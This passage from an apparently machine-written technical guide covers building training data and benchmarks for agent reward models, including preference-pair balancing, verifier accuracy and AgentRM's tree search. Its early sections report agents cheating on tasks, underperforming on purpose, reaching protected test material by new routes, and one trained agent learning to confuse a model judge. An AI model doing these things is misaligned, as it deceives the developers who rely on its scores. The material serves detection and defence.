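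These scores are far better than BenchShield's. The most likely reason is that METR compared misbehaviour with plainly benign runs, while BenchShield may have used harder cases. But the two tests differ in too many ways to be sure. Even METR's detector needs human follow-up. If 20 of 1,000 runs involved cheating, it would catch about 17 of them but also flag 49 clean runs.

MALT is better suited to testing a reward model than to training one. It has only 103 unprompted cheating runs, and METR says the prompted examples are often obvious. Since Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced all the prompted underperformance, a reward model could learn to penalize that model's style. The labels also include failed attempts to cheat, which suits the "means allowed" mark, but the developer needs a separate mark for whether the agent fulfilled the request.

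*The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reused 1,132 of the runs to build a benchmark of agents' decisions, in which the recorded outcomes show which of two directions was better. If an agent cheated to get a high score, its outcome could make the wrong direction look better, so this kind of reuse also needs the behaviour labels.

### When the judge can't see the forbidden action

A judge may apply the right rule and still miss an action that its input leaves out. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) hid parts of finished runs to test whether correct verdicts survive, a property they call "verification transport". Their published pass criterion, which resembles the two-part label, requires the agent to complete the user's request correctly and take no unauthorized action prompted by instructions in a tool's output or a web page. It does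 not cover agents that cheat on their own initiative.

The study used about 2,200 recorded runs and pairs of runs from four benchmarks and adapted the criterion to each benchmark. Seven language models served as judges, with four judging procedures. The run and the correct answer stayed the same while the researchers changed how much of the record each judge saw. The judge first saw the full record, then the same run with a block of tool calls hidden, with a block presented as work delegated to another agent, or with the earlier history removed. Finally, it saw the record with the missing part restored.

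| Evidence hidden | Correct verdicts that became wrong or missing | Share of these recovered with the evidence restored |
|---|---|---|
| Block of tool calls | 31.0% | 87.9% |
| Delegated work | 30.9% | 86.9% |
| Earlier history | 20.3% | 79.8% |

Most outright reversals were in the dangerous direction, from rejecting a bad run to passing it. On the two benchmarks with clear positive and negative verdicts, judges that gave a direct answer passed 41.3% of the bad runs they had rejected on the full record, but rejected only 6.6% of the good runs they had accepted. Judges that could abstain when the evidence was insufficient passed fewer of those bad runs (29.4%), but more often gave no verdict.

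The test was harsh, since real summaries usually keep more than a marker in place of the missing steps. Some of the change was also noise. In a smaller experiment, asking again with the evidence still missing recovered 23% to 33% of the lost verdicts. Restoring the full evidence recovered 74% to 83%, so the missing evidence was still the main factor.

Developers should label runs from the full record and send abstentions to a person instead of marking them as failures. The reward model's input must also include the offending action. If it omits the step where the agent paid without asking, a forbidden success and a permitted one can look identical but have opposite labels.

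### New forms of cheating

A developer can only label cheating that someone has noticed. METR searched for familiar signs of cheating, so MALT probably lacks forms that don't show those signs. Data from older agents also misses much of the cheating that newer agents do. Among tasks that both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed, Luo and colleagues found 70 on which only the newer model cheated and one on which only the older model did.

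Training can produce new forbidden ways to succeed. *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of agents in changing environments, describes an agent that was trained on the verdicts of the benchmark's checker and learned to write output that confused the model judge inside it. An extra check on style stopped this, but someone had to spot the problem first.

Closing one route may also leave another open. Luo and colleagues blocked a known way to reach protected test material and confirmed, by replaying the old attempt, that it no longer worked. But when they ran agents again, one of seven attempts reached the material by a different route.

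However, not every new trick needs a new label. Luo and colleagues could fit most new cases into their existing categories. Asking the judge the broad question of whether the means were allowed can also catch tricks that a fixed list would miss, if the judge recognises them. Developers can look for gaps by having people review a random sample of passing trajectories that no detector flagged. They can also leave one known form of cheating out of training and test whether the reward model still gives it a low score.

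## Building preference pairs and balancing the dataset

If an agent passes a task k times in n rollouts, the task yields k(n − k) preference pairs, because each success can be paired with each failure. With eight rollouts, a task passed four times yields 16 pairs, and a task passed once yields 7. With 32 rollouts, a task passed 16 times yields 256 pairs, and a task passed once yields 31.

If the developer trains on every pair, tasks of medium difficulty make up a disproportionate share of the data. Suppose a third of the tasks are hard and the agent passes each only once, a third are medium and it passes half its attempts, and a third are easy and it fails each only once. The table shows the medium tasks' share of the training pairs.

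| Rollouts per task | All pairs | At most eight pairs per task | Every task weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 53% | 36% | 33% |
| 32 | 81% | 33% | 33% |

The simplest correction is to cap the number of pairs per task. Pan and colleagues form at most eight pairs per task from coding attempts. The alternative is to keep every pair and multiply its loss by 1/(k(n − k)), where k is the number of the task's n attempts that passed, so that each task's weights add up to 1. With eight attempts per task, a pair then has a weight of 1/16 if the task was passed four times and 1/7 if it was passed once.

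Neither correction stops a single trajectory from appearing too often. If an agent passes a task once in eight attempts, that success appears in all seven pairs, so mislabeling it spoils them all. If the agent passes four times, a wrong label spoils only four of the 16 pairs. A sensible limit is therefore two or three pairs for a task with a single success or a single failure. On other tasks, the developer can pick pairs that use the trajectories equally often. For example, eight pairs from the task passed four times can include every trajectory twice.

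### When pairs are worth using

Preference pairs from the same task have a clear advantage over outcome labels because the task's difficulty cancels out. Both trajectories start from the same instruction, so a reward model can't lower its loss by learning that flight bookings usually fail. A model trained on outcome labels can, but that knowledge doesn't help it choose between two attempts at the same booking.

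Preference pairs are better for best-of-N selection, while outcome labels are better when the developer needs a probability of success, for example to filter trajectories with a single cut-off. If a reliable executable check is available, the developer can train on both by adding the pair loss to the outcome loss on tasks where some trajectories succeed and others fail.

### Building pairs without an executable check

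Plan-RewardBench, the benchmark that Wang and colleagues built to test reward models on whole trajectories, is a detailed example of how to form pairs when no program can decide which attempt is better. It has 1,171 pairs, and the pipeline has six stages:

1. **Tasks.** The tasks come from Toucan, a public collection of tool-use tasks on real MCP servers.
2. **Rollouts.** Six language models, including Qwen-Max, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, attempt the tasks in two agent frameworks, with varied prompts and temperatures.
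3. **Edits.** Fixed rules insert faults such as a dropped budget limit, an arithmetic mistake or a repeated failed call. Separately, GPT-5 makes minimal edits to the best trajectories, each introducing one fault. Unedited rollouts make up 70% of the trajectories, minimal edits 22% and rule-based edits 8%.
4. **Scoring.** Three judges, built on Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, score each trajectory from 1 to 5, and the median counts. Cases in which the scores differ by two points or more, or the judges disagree about a critical fault, go to a further review. Wang and colleagues discard those that remain unclear.
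5. **Pairing.** A high-scoring trajectory is matched with a lower-scoring one for the same task. Some pairs differ by one point and others by more, and the selection balances length and the share of text that comes from tools.
6. **Final checks.** A judge compares the two trajectories directly, and the pair stays only if the verdict agrees with the scores. People then audit a sample.

The minimal edits change only what the agent writes and leave every tool call and output as recorded. On the cable task, one could change "2-metre" to "3-metre" in the final message of a successful run. The reward model can find this fault only by comparing the message with the tool outputs. Deleting the agent's choice of black would be a poor edit, because the recorded cart would still contain a black cable. The reward model could learn to reject records that could not have occurred instead of wrong orders.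 A developer who wants to change an action should rerun the agent from that point.

A reward model could also learn to penalize GPT-5's phrasing, because GPT-5 wrote the minimal edits and the edited trajectories serve mainly as rejected examples. One remedy is to have GPT-5 reword some good trajectories without changing their meaning.

Two annotators audited 291 pairs. Their chance-corrected agreement with each other, where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.71 on planning to 0.86 on safety. These scores show that people can apply the criteria consistently, but they don't measure how often people agree with the judges' labels.

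The benchmark has four families of pairs:

| Family | Pairs | What the better agent does | Most common fault on the rejected side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety refusal | 51 | Refuses harmful requests promptly and helps with harmless ones | Complying with a harmful request (44%) |
| Irrelevant or unavailable tools | 275 | Answers directly, or admits that no tool can help | Claiming to have used a tool (44%) |
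| Complex planning | 484 | Completes every part of the request without wasted calls | Repeating calls whose results it already had (54%) |
| Error recovery | 361 | Works out why a call failed and changes its approach | Repeating the failed call unchanged (27%) |

The safety pairs may still contain a shortcut. Preferred trajectories average 1,219 tokens and rejected ones 2,233, so a rule that picks the shorter trajectory might do well. A few very long trajectories could account for some of this gap. In the other families, the average lengths are almost equal.

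### Accuracy by family and length

Wang and colleagues tested 21 existing models on these pairs. Scalar reward models give each trajectory a number, while generative reward models and prompted judges read both trajectories, write a critique and choose the better one. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy in each group, where guessing would score 50%. It splits planning by difficulty and by whether the user sends one message or several.

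| Pairs | Six scalar reward models | Three generative reward models | Twelve prompted judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety refusal | 49–59% | 57–62% | 41–85% |
| Irrelevant or unavailable tools | 55–67% | 61–69% | 50–76% |
| Error recovery | 49–75% | 62–67% | 52–75% |
| Planning, one message, easy | 56–80% | 72–75% | 57–85% |
| Planning, one message, hard | 45–74% | 68–71% | 49–75% |
| Planning, several messages, easy | 59–74% | 65–68% | 55–75% |
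| Planning, several messages, hard | 49–66% | 59–62% | 36–69% |

No model did well in every category. GPT-5 had the highest accuracy on safety (85%) but scored 46% on the hardest planning pairs. Qwen-Plus had the highest average but scored only 56% on safety. With just 51 safety pairs, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so none of the scalar reward models was clearly better than guessing on safety. GPT-5's lead on safety and Gemini 3 Flash's lead on irrelevant tools may be partly due to the labels, which came from closely related models.

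The critiques help explain the mistakes. When a user changed a request midway, weak judges often rewarded the agent for completing the original plan. In the family with irrelevant tools, judges tended to prefer agents that made unnecessary calls over those that simply answered. Training pairs in which the better agent does less could counter this preference.

Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs below 4,000 tokens but fell sharply above 32,000, where several models did worse than guessing. The drop was steepest for prompted judges, which have to read both trajectories at once. However, the evidence for very long inputs is limited. No trajectory in the benchmark exceeds 30,000 tokens, and average lengths are between about 1,200 and 6,600, so few pairs can have a combined length above 32,000.

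The results differ when trajectory length is measured in turns instead of tokens. Between trajectories of 16–20 turns and those of more than 30, average accuracy fell from 65% to 52% for scalar reward models but only from 72% to 66% for judges. Both groups also did worse on trajectories of up to five turns than on those of 16–20.

Wang and colleagues also used five of the evaluators to choose among four attempts on another tool-use benchmark. The agent scored 48.7 with its first attempt and would have scored 61.5 with perfect selection. Qwen-Plus raised the score to 55.1, about half the possible gain, while the weakest evaluator raised it to 49.4. Accuracy on these pairs therefore seems to predict how useful an evaluator is for best-of-N selection, though five evaluators are too few to show how closely. Wang and colleagues propose the pipeline as a recipe for training data, but they tested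 existing models, so the results don't show how well a reward model would learn from such pairs.

### Balancing pairs by source, gap and complexity

Li and colleagues built a training set of 30,000 pairs for their ToolRM reward models, which share a name with Agarwal and colleagues' project. The pairs in Li's set compare single responses rather than whole trajectories, but the sampling method would work for either.

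Li and colleagues cut recorded trajectories into pieces that end just before an agent's response and have five models write new responses. A rule scores each response from 0 to 1 by comparing its tool calls with the original ones. If the original call added one A17 cable to the cart, a response that adds two gets 0.5, because one of the two arguments matches. A response that calls a different tool gets 0. They drop a piece if all its responses score 1 or none does, and then pair responses with different scores.

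From these candidates, the sampling method favours complex tasks, counted by tool calls plus arguments, while keeping two other properties as even as possible:

- **Source.** One of the seven source datasets, APIGen, supplies half of the 118,750 pieces, all from single-turn tasks. Random sampling would give it far more weight than the multi-turn datasets.
- **Preference size.** This is the gap between the two scores. A pair scored 1 and 0 has a large gap and is probably easy to judge, while a pair scored 1 and 0.8 is closer.

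Li and colleagues gave up single scores because the model imitated the distribution of the scores. Randomly ordering the responses in each pair also solves this problem. The first response is then better half of the time, so learning how often each answer occurs doesn't help the model.

They tested the result on 2,983 comparisons from a benchmark whose tasks they had kept out of training. A generative model had to choose correctly with the pair shown in both orders, so guessing would score about 25%.

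| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| 30,000 randomly sampled pairs | 67.2% |
| 30,000 balanced pairs, no written criteria in the prompt | 68.7% |
| 30,000 balanced pairs, with criteria | 71.9% |

Training on randomly sampled pairs produced two thirds of the gain, and balanced sampling added the rest. The experiment doesn't show which kind of balance mattered, because random sampling removed all three at once. Random sampling also lowered the average complexity from 5.83 to 4.43, so the additional gain from balanced sampling may come mostly from harder tasks.

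Accuracy peaked at 30,000 pairs and was lower at 40,000. The sampler takes the most complex tasks first, so the average task gets simpler as the dataset grows. The decline is a reason to check what each additional batch contains, but it doesn't show that reward models stop benefiting from more data at 30,000 pairs.

### Comparing decisions and successful runs

A pass-or-fail label on a long trajectory gives no hint of which decision mattered. Pan and colleagues therefore look for forks, points at which an agent could have gone in two directions and one led to a better outcome. They find them in two ways:

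- **Parallel attempts.** A language model reads a passing and a failing attempt at the same task, finds where they diverge and describes both directions in neutral wording.
- **Detours.** The model looks for a single run in which the agent tries one approach, meets an observed failure and recovers with another. The abandoned approach and the recovery form the comparison.

Detours are particularly useful for filling gaps in a dataset. If an agent passes a task in all eight runs, there are no failed runs to pair with the successful ones, but some of the successful runs may contain a detour that can be used to build a pair.

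The language model's own criteria cut the 4,657 candidate forks to 1,809. Four judges then tried to choose from the two descriptions alone, and Pan and colleagues discarded any fork that all four got right, which left 729. The judges then saw the full record, and Pan and colleagues kept the 502 forks on which all four agreed with the label. Testing judges on the descriptions alone is worth copying for any set of pairs, because it removes examples whose wording gives away the answer.

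Two people reviewed 100 of the forks. After seeing the outcomes, they agreed with the label in 170 of the 172 judgments in which they had a clear preference. They had no clear preference in the other 28, so the 98.8% agreement that Pan and colleagues report leaves out the most doubtful cases.

Choosing without hindsight is much harder. The best of 14 language models chose correctly in both orders on 59.7% of the forks, where guessing would give 25%. Average accuracy was 62% when the prefix already contained the deciding fact and 21% when that fact emerged only after substantial further work. A reward model that scores unfinished trajectories would face the same difficulty, so training it on fork labels may require it to predict facts that aren't yet in the record.

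Pan and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model on half of the software tasks, and its accuracy on the other half rose from 30.0% to 47.9%. They trained it on reasoning from a copy of the model that had been given the right answers, because they expected a model trained on the labels alone to memorize them. All the software tasks come from 11 repositories, so the result is evidence about new tasks rather than new codebases.

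These labels are more detailed than a single label for the whole run, but they still come from outcomes, so they never rank two successful attempts by efficiency or care. The planning criteria in Plan-RewardBench do consider efficiency, giving a complete run a 5 if it has no redundant calls and a 4 if it has one or two. A developer who wants such comparisons should make them only between clean successes. Otherwise, the reward model may learn to prefer an efficient failure to a slow success.

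### How many trajectories, and how many passes

The most controlled experiments on the data mixture use coding agents, because tests can label large numbers of trajectories. Shum and colleagues varied one property of the training data at a time and evaluated each reward model on 32 attempts at each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified issues. They measured AUROC, best-of-32 performance and calibration error (the average gap between the scores and the actual success rate).

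With fewer than 5,000 training trajectories, choosing among more attempts sometimes lowered the share of issues solved, as it did in Cobbe and colleagues' mathematics experiments. Results improved up to about 25,000 trajectories and then levelled off. Calibration error kept falling, from 0.481 with 500 trajectories to about 0.07 with 100,000.

Next, they kept the total fixed and changed the ratio of passes to failures. Qwen3-Coder-Flash and the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max produced the test attempts:

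| Passes to failures | AUROC: Flash | AUROC: Max | Calibration error: Flash | Calibration error: Max | Best-of-32: Flash | Best-of-32: Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.805 | 0.755 | 0.080 | 0.121 | 62.0% | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.782 | 0.734 | 0.132 | 0.157 | 60.8% | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.789 | 0.736 | 0.235 | 0.371 | 61.0% | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.789 | 0.742 | 0.185 | 0.299 | 61.6% | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.778 | 0.738 | 0.349 | 0.541 | 60.2% | 70.6% |

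Shum and colleagues chose a 2:1 ratio of passes to failures and tried nothing higher because passes were scarce. That ratio had the best AUROC for both agents, but changing the ratio barely affected best-of-32 results. The gap between 62.0% and 60.2% is nine issues out of 500, and the best result for Max came from a 1:4 ratio.

The ratio of passes to failures has its largest effect on calibration, and the agents' own success rates probably explain much of it. Flash solves 51.6% of the issues on a single attempt and Max solves 67.0%, so a training set with two passes for every failure resembles the test. A reward model trained mostly on failures learns to predict failure and scores these agents too low. For an agent that succeeds 10% of the time, a 2:1 ratio would probably make the scores too high.

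If only the ratio differs between training and use, the developer can correct the scores without retraining. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and:

corrected odds = model's odds × (odds of a pass in use / odds of a pass in training)

Suppose a model trained on passing and failing trajectories at a 2:1 ratio gives a trajectory a score of 0.8, which is odds of 4. If the agent actually passes 10% of the time, its odds of passing are 1/9. The corrected odds are 4 × (1/9) / 2 = 0.22, which is a probability of 18%. The correction doesn't change the ranking, so it doesn't affect best-of-N.

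A fixed ratio can also waste data. If 20,000 rollouts contain 4,000 passes, a set with a 2:1 ratio of passes to failures can hold only 6,000 trajectories, and a 1:1 set only 8,000. Giving the passes more weight in the loss keeps all 20,000. The developer should also check the ratio within each source and agent, not just overall.

### Mixing agents and sources

Shum and colleagues also compared training data from the agent being judged, from Claude Sonnet 4 and from both. They separately varied the source of the tasks, using SWE-Gym, SWE-smith and SWE-rebench, another collection of real GitHub issues.

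| Training data | AUROC: Flash | AUROC: Max | Calibration error: Flash | Calibration error: Max | Best-of-32: Flash | Best-of-32: Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same agent | 0.785 | 0.727 | 0.148 | 0.067 | 58.6% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.778 | 0.728 | 0.113 | 0.145 | 58.2% | 70.6% |
| Both agents | 0.804 | 0.751 | 0.033 | 0.082 | 59.6% | 70.2% |
| SWE-rebench | 0.814 | 0.774 | 0.076 | 0.048 | 61.2% | 71.8% |
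| SWE-smith | 0.781 | 0.736 | 0.033 | 0.039 | 58.4% | 70.0% |
| SWE-Gym | 0.776 | 0.742 | 0.087 | 0.044 | 58.8% | 71.4% |
| SWE-Gym and SWE-smith | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.034 | 0.035 | 60.2% | 72.0% |
| All three sources | 0.807 | 0.766 | 0.067 | 0.033 | 61.2% | 71.8% |

Reward models trained on another agent's trajectories did almost as well as those trained on the target agent's own. Combining the two sources raised AUROC by about 0.02 for both test agents, but best-of-32 performance improved for one and fell slightly for the other. A developer with too few trajectories from the target agent can therefore add some from another agent, at least when both agents do the same kind of work in the same scaffold.

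Combining data sources helped only when the sources were weak. SWE-Gym and SWE-smith together almost matched SWE-rebench, although each had a clearly worse AUROC on its own. Adding both to SWE-rebench did not improve the ranking. Shum and colleagues still used mostly SWE-rebench with some data from the other two, for calibration and volume. A developer should test each source separately before mixing them, since one good source may work as well as all three combined.

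The yes-or-no training method that Shum and colleagues use comes from SWE-Gym's 2024 verifier, which was trained only on SWE-Gym tasks and built on an older 32-billion-parameter model. When that verifier was used to choose among 32 attempts by newer agents, Flash solved 51.2% of the issues and Max 65.4%, both slightly less than with a single attempt. Yet its AUROC for Flash was 0.776, almost the same as the 0.783 of Shum and colleagues' final model, which raised Flash to 62.0%.

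The most plausible explanation is that the AUROC pools all 500 issues, so a verifier can score well by recognising easy issues, even though this doesn't help it choose between attempts at the same issue. The verifier's input limit of about 32,000 tokens, too short for most of these trajectories, probably hurt it as well. A developer comparing data mixtures should therefore also measure accuracy within each task.

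### A large coding dataset from one agent

In *SWE-CRITIX*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained a verifier on far more data from a single agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B in the OpenHands scaffold. They started with 258,000 trajectories on 51,000 issues from 1,655 repositories and used unit tests to label them. They removed trajectories that were longer than 64,000 tokens or had no submitted patch, which made up 16% of the total, and set aside a random 20% of the issues for testing.

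Hu and Chong used pairs of attempts to produce explanations, then used individually labeled attempts for the final training. In the first stage, GPT-5.5 compared a passing and a failing attempt at the same issue and explained why one passed and the other failed. The researchers then trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 10,390 trajectories with these explanations. In the second stage, they used reinforcement learning to train the model to judge single trajectories, rewarding it when its verdict matched the test results. For this stage, they kept every remaining failure and added an equal number of passes, cycling through the issues to avoid filling the set with passes from a few easy ones.

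Accuracy rose from 57% before training to 66% after the first stage and 78% after the second. But 66% of the test trajectories are passes, so always answering "pass" would match the first stage. The table gives the final model's results by source:

| Source of the issues | Accuracy if always answering "pass" | Accuracy of the final model | Passes recognised | Failures recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
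| R2E-Gym | 68% | 62% | 67% | 52% |
| SWE-rebench | 65% | 78% | 79% | 77% |
| SWE-smith | 66% | 82% | 92% | 61% |
| All | 66% | 78% | 85% | 64% |

On R2E-Gym, another collection of coding tasks, the trained model was less accurate than giving the same answer every time. Hu and Chong suggest that the small amount of R2E-Gym data may be responsible. Sampling the sources more evenly would directly test their explanation. R2E-Gym makes up 13% of the test set, so the model's poor performance there has little effect on its overall accuracy. The model is most accurate on SWE-smith, but it misses 39% of the failures there, a serious weakness in a verifier meant to catch bad patches.

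The test set holds out issues but not repositories, agents or scaffolds. With about 31 issues per repository, a random split will put most repositories in both the training and test sets. Hu and Chong report no tests outside this distribution and list more agents, scaffolds and class ratios as future work. Their results therefore show that a large dataset from one agent can train a fairly good judge of that agent on issues similar to those in its training data.

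### Dividing 20,000 rollouts

Suppose a developer can run 20,000 rollouts and has plenty of tasks, of which 30% have a pass rate of 0.05, 40% have 0.5 and 30% have 0.95. Running a task n times gives n(n − 1)/2 combinations of two rollouts. If the task's pass rate is p, each combination contains one pass and one failure with probability 2p(1 − p), so the task yields n(n − 1)p(1 − p) preference pairs on average. The table gives rounded averages.

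| Rollouts per task | Tasks | Tasks with both outcomes | Of these, hard or easy | All pairs | Pairs with a cap of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 2,570 | 570 | 2,600 | 2,600 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 2,310 | 560 | 7,700 | 7,700 |
| 8 | 2,500 | 1,500 | 500 | 18,000 | 11,500 |
| 16 | 1,250 | 920 | 420 | 38,600 | 7,400 |
| 32 | 625 | 550 | 300 | 79,700 | 4,400 |

The last row has 31 times as many pairs as the first, but both use 20,000 trajectories. The additional pairs are mostly new combinations of the same attempts, while the number of useful tasks falls by almost four fifths. With the cap, eight rollouts per task give the most pairs. Few of the hard and easy tasks are lost, because the chance of seeing a rare outcome on each task rises almost as fast as the number of tasks falls.

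The developer can get both outcomes on more tasks by running the rollouts in two steps. Each task first gets four rollouts, and only tasks with four identical outcomes get four more. The budget then covers about 3,250 tasks. About 1,950 of them have both outcomes, which is 30% more than with eight rollouts for every task, and about 660 of those are hard or easy. The cap leaves about 8,300 pairs, fewer than the 11,500 from the simpler plan but spread over more tasks.

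A developer who trains on outcome labels can use all 20,000 trajectories under every plan, which favours more tasks with about four rollouts each. That total is also close to the 25,000 at which Shum and colleagues' best-of-N results levelled off, though that point may differ in other domains.

Splitting a task's rollouts among several agents leaves fewer pairs that compare attempts by the same agent. If two agents each make four of the eight rollouts and both have a pass rate of 0.5, a task yields 14 pairs on average, but only six are same-agent pairs. A developer who wants to use only same-agent pairs, so that the reward model can't score well by recognising the agent, should give each task to one agent and rotate the agents across tasks of similar difficulty. Some tasks should still go to every agent, because otherwise the developer can't tell whether a low pass rate is due to a weak agent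 or hard tasks.

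## A worked case: AgentRM, trained on three environments and tested on nine

AgentRM is an early attempt to train one reward model for many kinds of agent task. Xia and colleagues released it in February 2025 and presented it at the ACL conference that July. They trained it on WebShop, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, then used it to choose among agents' attempts in those three environments and six new ones. The reward model and the main agent are both versions of Llama 3 8B, an open model from 2024. It is weak by current standards, so the scores are a poor guide to today's agents. AgentRM is still worth studying because it covers every step from expert demonstrations to tests in unfamiliar environments.

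### Growing the search trees

Xia and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on roughly a quarter of their expert trajectories to get a starting agent with basic competence. This agent then explored the remaining instructions without expert help.

| Environment | Expert trajectories for the starting agent | Instructions for tree search |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 1,938 | 8,488 |
| ALFWorld | 830 | 2,491 |
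| ScienceWorld | 370 | 1,113 |

WebShop supplies 70% of the instructions for tree search, so the mixture is far from even.

The agent builds one tree per instruction. Each node is a state, meaning the instruction and everything that has happened so far, and each branch is an action. A node has a visit count N and a value V, which is a running average of the rewards found below it. The search repeats four stages 40 times:

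1. **Selection.** Starting at the top of the tree, the search moves to the child with the highest score until it reaches a node without children. The score is V(child) + c √(ln N(parent) / (1 + N(child))), with c set to 0.5.
2. **Expansion.** The agent samples five possible next actions from that node. Identical actions merge, so the node may gain fewer than five children.
3. **Simulation.** From each new child, the agent finishes the task once by greedy decoding, which means always taking the most likely next token. The final reward becomes the child's value.
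4. **Value update.** The search adds the children's values to the averages of the selected node and every node above it.

The first term in the selection score favours actions that have led to high rewards, and the second favours actions that the search has rarely tried. Suppose the search has visited a WebShop start page nine times. One search query has a value of 0.6 after five visits, and another has a value of 0.5 after one visit. Their scores are 0.6 + 0.30 = 0.90 and 0.5 + 0.52 = 1.02, so the search explores the second query next.

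The value update is:

new V = (V × N + sum of the children's values) / (N + number of children)

If a node has a value of 0.5 and 4 visits, and it gains two children worth 1.0 and 0.5, its value becomes (0.5 × 4 + 1.0 + 0.5) / 6 = 0.583, with 6 visits. The same two values then update the node's ancestors. If its parent had a value of 0.4 and 10 visits, the parent's value becomes (0.4 × 10 + 1.0 + 0.5) / 12 = 0.458, with 12 visits.

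Merging identical actions can inflate these values. Suppose that on the cable's product page, the agent samples "add to cart" four times and "choose black" once. After merging, the page has two children, worth 0 and 1, which count equally and average 0.5, although the agent's chance of success from that page is closer to 0.2. Selection then sends more visits to the better branch, which raises the value further. AgentRM's step values are therefore higher than the agent's success rates wherever good actions are rare. This may do little harm when the reward model only has to rank attempts, but a developer shouldn't treat the values as probabilities of success.

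### From trees to training examples

The value of a new node depends on a single rollout and is very noisy, so Xia and colleagues discard every state with fewer than three visits. A tree can gain up to 200 states in 40 iterations, but their largest training set has 29 per instruction, or about 353,000 in total. The filter probably removes more bad states than good ones, because the search soon abandons branches with low values. A developer who wants the reward model to recognise hopeless positions could run extra rollouts from a sample of the abandoned branches instead of discarding them all.

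The reward model is a language model with an extra output layer that returns one number. It trains on the states that pass the filter, with the usual squared-error loss for step values.

Each new state needs its own rollout, but these rollouts start partway through the task, and the search stores them for reuse. The environment must also let the search return to earlier states. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that repeated rollouts are therefore infeasible for many agents, because an agent can't unsend an email or restore a deleted file. This objection applies more to live services than to sandboxes that a developer can copy and reset.

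Developers can also estimate step values without branching. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) samples 16 complete trajectories per task and uses temporal-difference learning, which labels each step using the final reward and the reward model's own predictions for later steps. Running 16 rollouts from every step of one trajectory instead used 1.9 times as many tokens on WebShop. Best-of-8 success was 64.5% with temporal-difference labels and 63.5% with repeated rollouts. The test covered only 100 WebShop tasks, so the evidence for lower token use is stronger than the evidence for higher success. The repeated-rollout labels were also cruder than AgentRM's, since a step counted as good if any rollout from it succeeded.

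### Step rewards learned from outcomes alone

Xia and colleagues built a second reward model without any trees. They sampled 16 complete rollouts per instruction and trained only on the final rewards. This model is a language model that starts from the same weights as a frozen reference copy, and its score depends on how much more likely it finds the agent's actions than the copy does:

score = β Σ ln(probability under the trained model / probability under the reference copy)

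Training pushes the total towards the trajectory's final reward, so each action's term in the sum serves as an implicit step reward. AgentRM uses β = 0.05. Suppose a successful cable order has five actions whose logarithms are 2, 2, 10, 3 and 3. They add up to 20, and multiplying by β gives a score of 1.0, which matches a pass. If the third action was choosing black, it receives 0.5 of that credit. However, the loss constrains only the total, so the credit may go to the wrong action.

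Unpredictable observations cause another problem. If the shop may or may not report that a cable is sold out, the expected reward can change after an action for reasons unrelated to the action's quality. Oh and colleagues show that the logarithm then no longer equals the step's reward. If reinforcement learning has reached the best possible result, the logarithm still measures how much better an action is than the agent's average action in the same state.

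They apply this to existing models without training a reward model. The score compares a model after reinforcement learning with an earlier version of itself. Using it to choose among eight attempts raised average success on four benchmarks from 33.1% for an average attempt to 38.8% with the agent Gemma4-4B, and from 54.7% to 62.1% with Qwen3.5-9B. They chose how to combine token scores separately for each task, which inflates these figures, but they report that a fixed method also beat the alternatives. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) instead trains an implicit reward model alongside the agent, which requires no extra rollouts or step labels.

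In AgentRM's main test, the version trained on search trees scored 61.5 and the version trained on outcomes scored 54.7. But the tree search could use up to 200 partial rollouts per instruction, while the outcome version used 16 complete ones, so the test doesn't show which method makes better use of the same compute. When choosing among the fine-tuned starting agent's attempts on ALFWorld, both versions raised its success rate from 71.6% to 94.8%. On WebShop and ScienceWorld, the tree-search version was about five points ahead. The results below are for the tree-search version unless otherwise stated.

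### Results in nine environments

For the main test, Xia and colleagues used the original Llama 3 8B as the agent, because fine-tuning had made it worse in unfamiliar environments. They compared a single greedy-decoded attempt with the reward model's choice from five sampled attempts. Scores are out of 100, and most measure the average share of a task completed.

| Environment | Used to train the reward model? | Greedy decoding | Best-of-5 | Change |
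|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Yes | 57.8 | 62.4 | +4.6 |
| ALFWorld | Yes | 51.1 | 67.7 | +16.6 |
| ScienceWorld | Yes | 48.5 | 50.1 | +1.6 |
| BabyAI (following instructions in a grid world) | No | 52.1 | 70.6 | +18.5 |
| Jericho (text adventures) | No | 22.5 | 30.0 | +7.5 |
| Pddl (planning games) | No | 37.7 | 33.3 | −4.4 |
| Maze | No | 52.0 | 80.0 | +28.0 |
| ToolQuery (looking up weather, films and research papers) | No | 76.1 | 82.1 | +6.0 |
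| ToolOperation (editing to-do lists and spreadsheets) | No | 41.6 | 43.9 | +2.3 |
| Overall, weighted by number of test tasks | | 52.7 | 61.5 | +8.8 |

The reward model helped in five of the six held-out environments. Scores rose by an average of 9.7 points there and 7.6 in the training environments, so the benefit wasn't limited to the environments it was trained on. An untrained Llama 3 8B, prompted to choose among five attempts, scored only 52.1 overall, which suggests that the training mattered.

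The gains were very uneven, though. The 28-point gain on Maze probably represents only seven more solved mazes, since every Maze score in the paper is a multiple of 4, which fits a test set of 25. Xia and colleagues note that BabyAI resembles ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. The two tool environments are further from the training data, and their gains were smaller.

Transfer to mathematics and programming was negligible. Best-of-5 changed the agent's score from 81.1 to 79.1 on one mathematics benchmark, from 48.4 to 49.2 on another, and from 13.3 to 13.9 on programming contests. Xia and colleagues take this as a sign that the reward model learned general reasoning abilities. Choosing randomly among the five attempts could produce much the same scores, so they are better evidence that the reward model didn't transfer.

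### Greedy decoding and random choice

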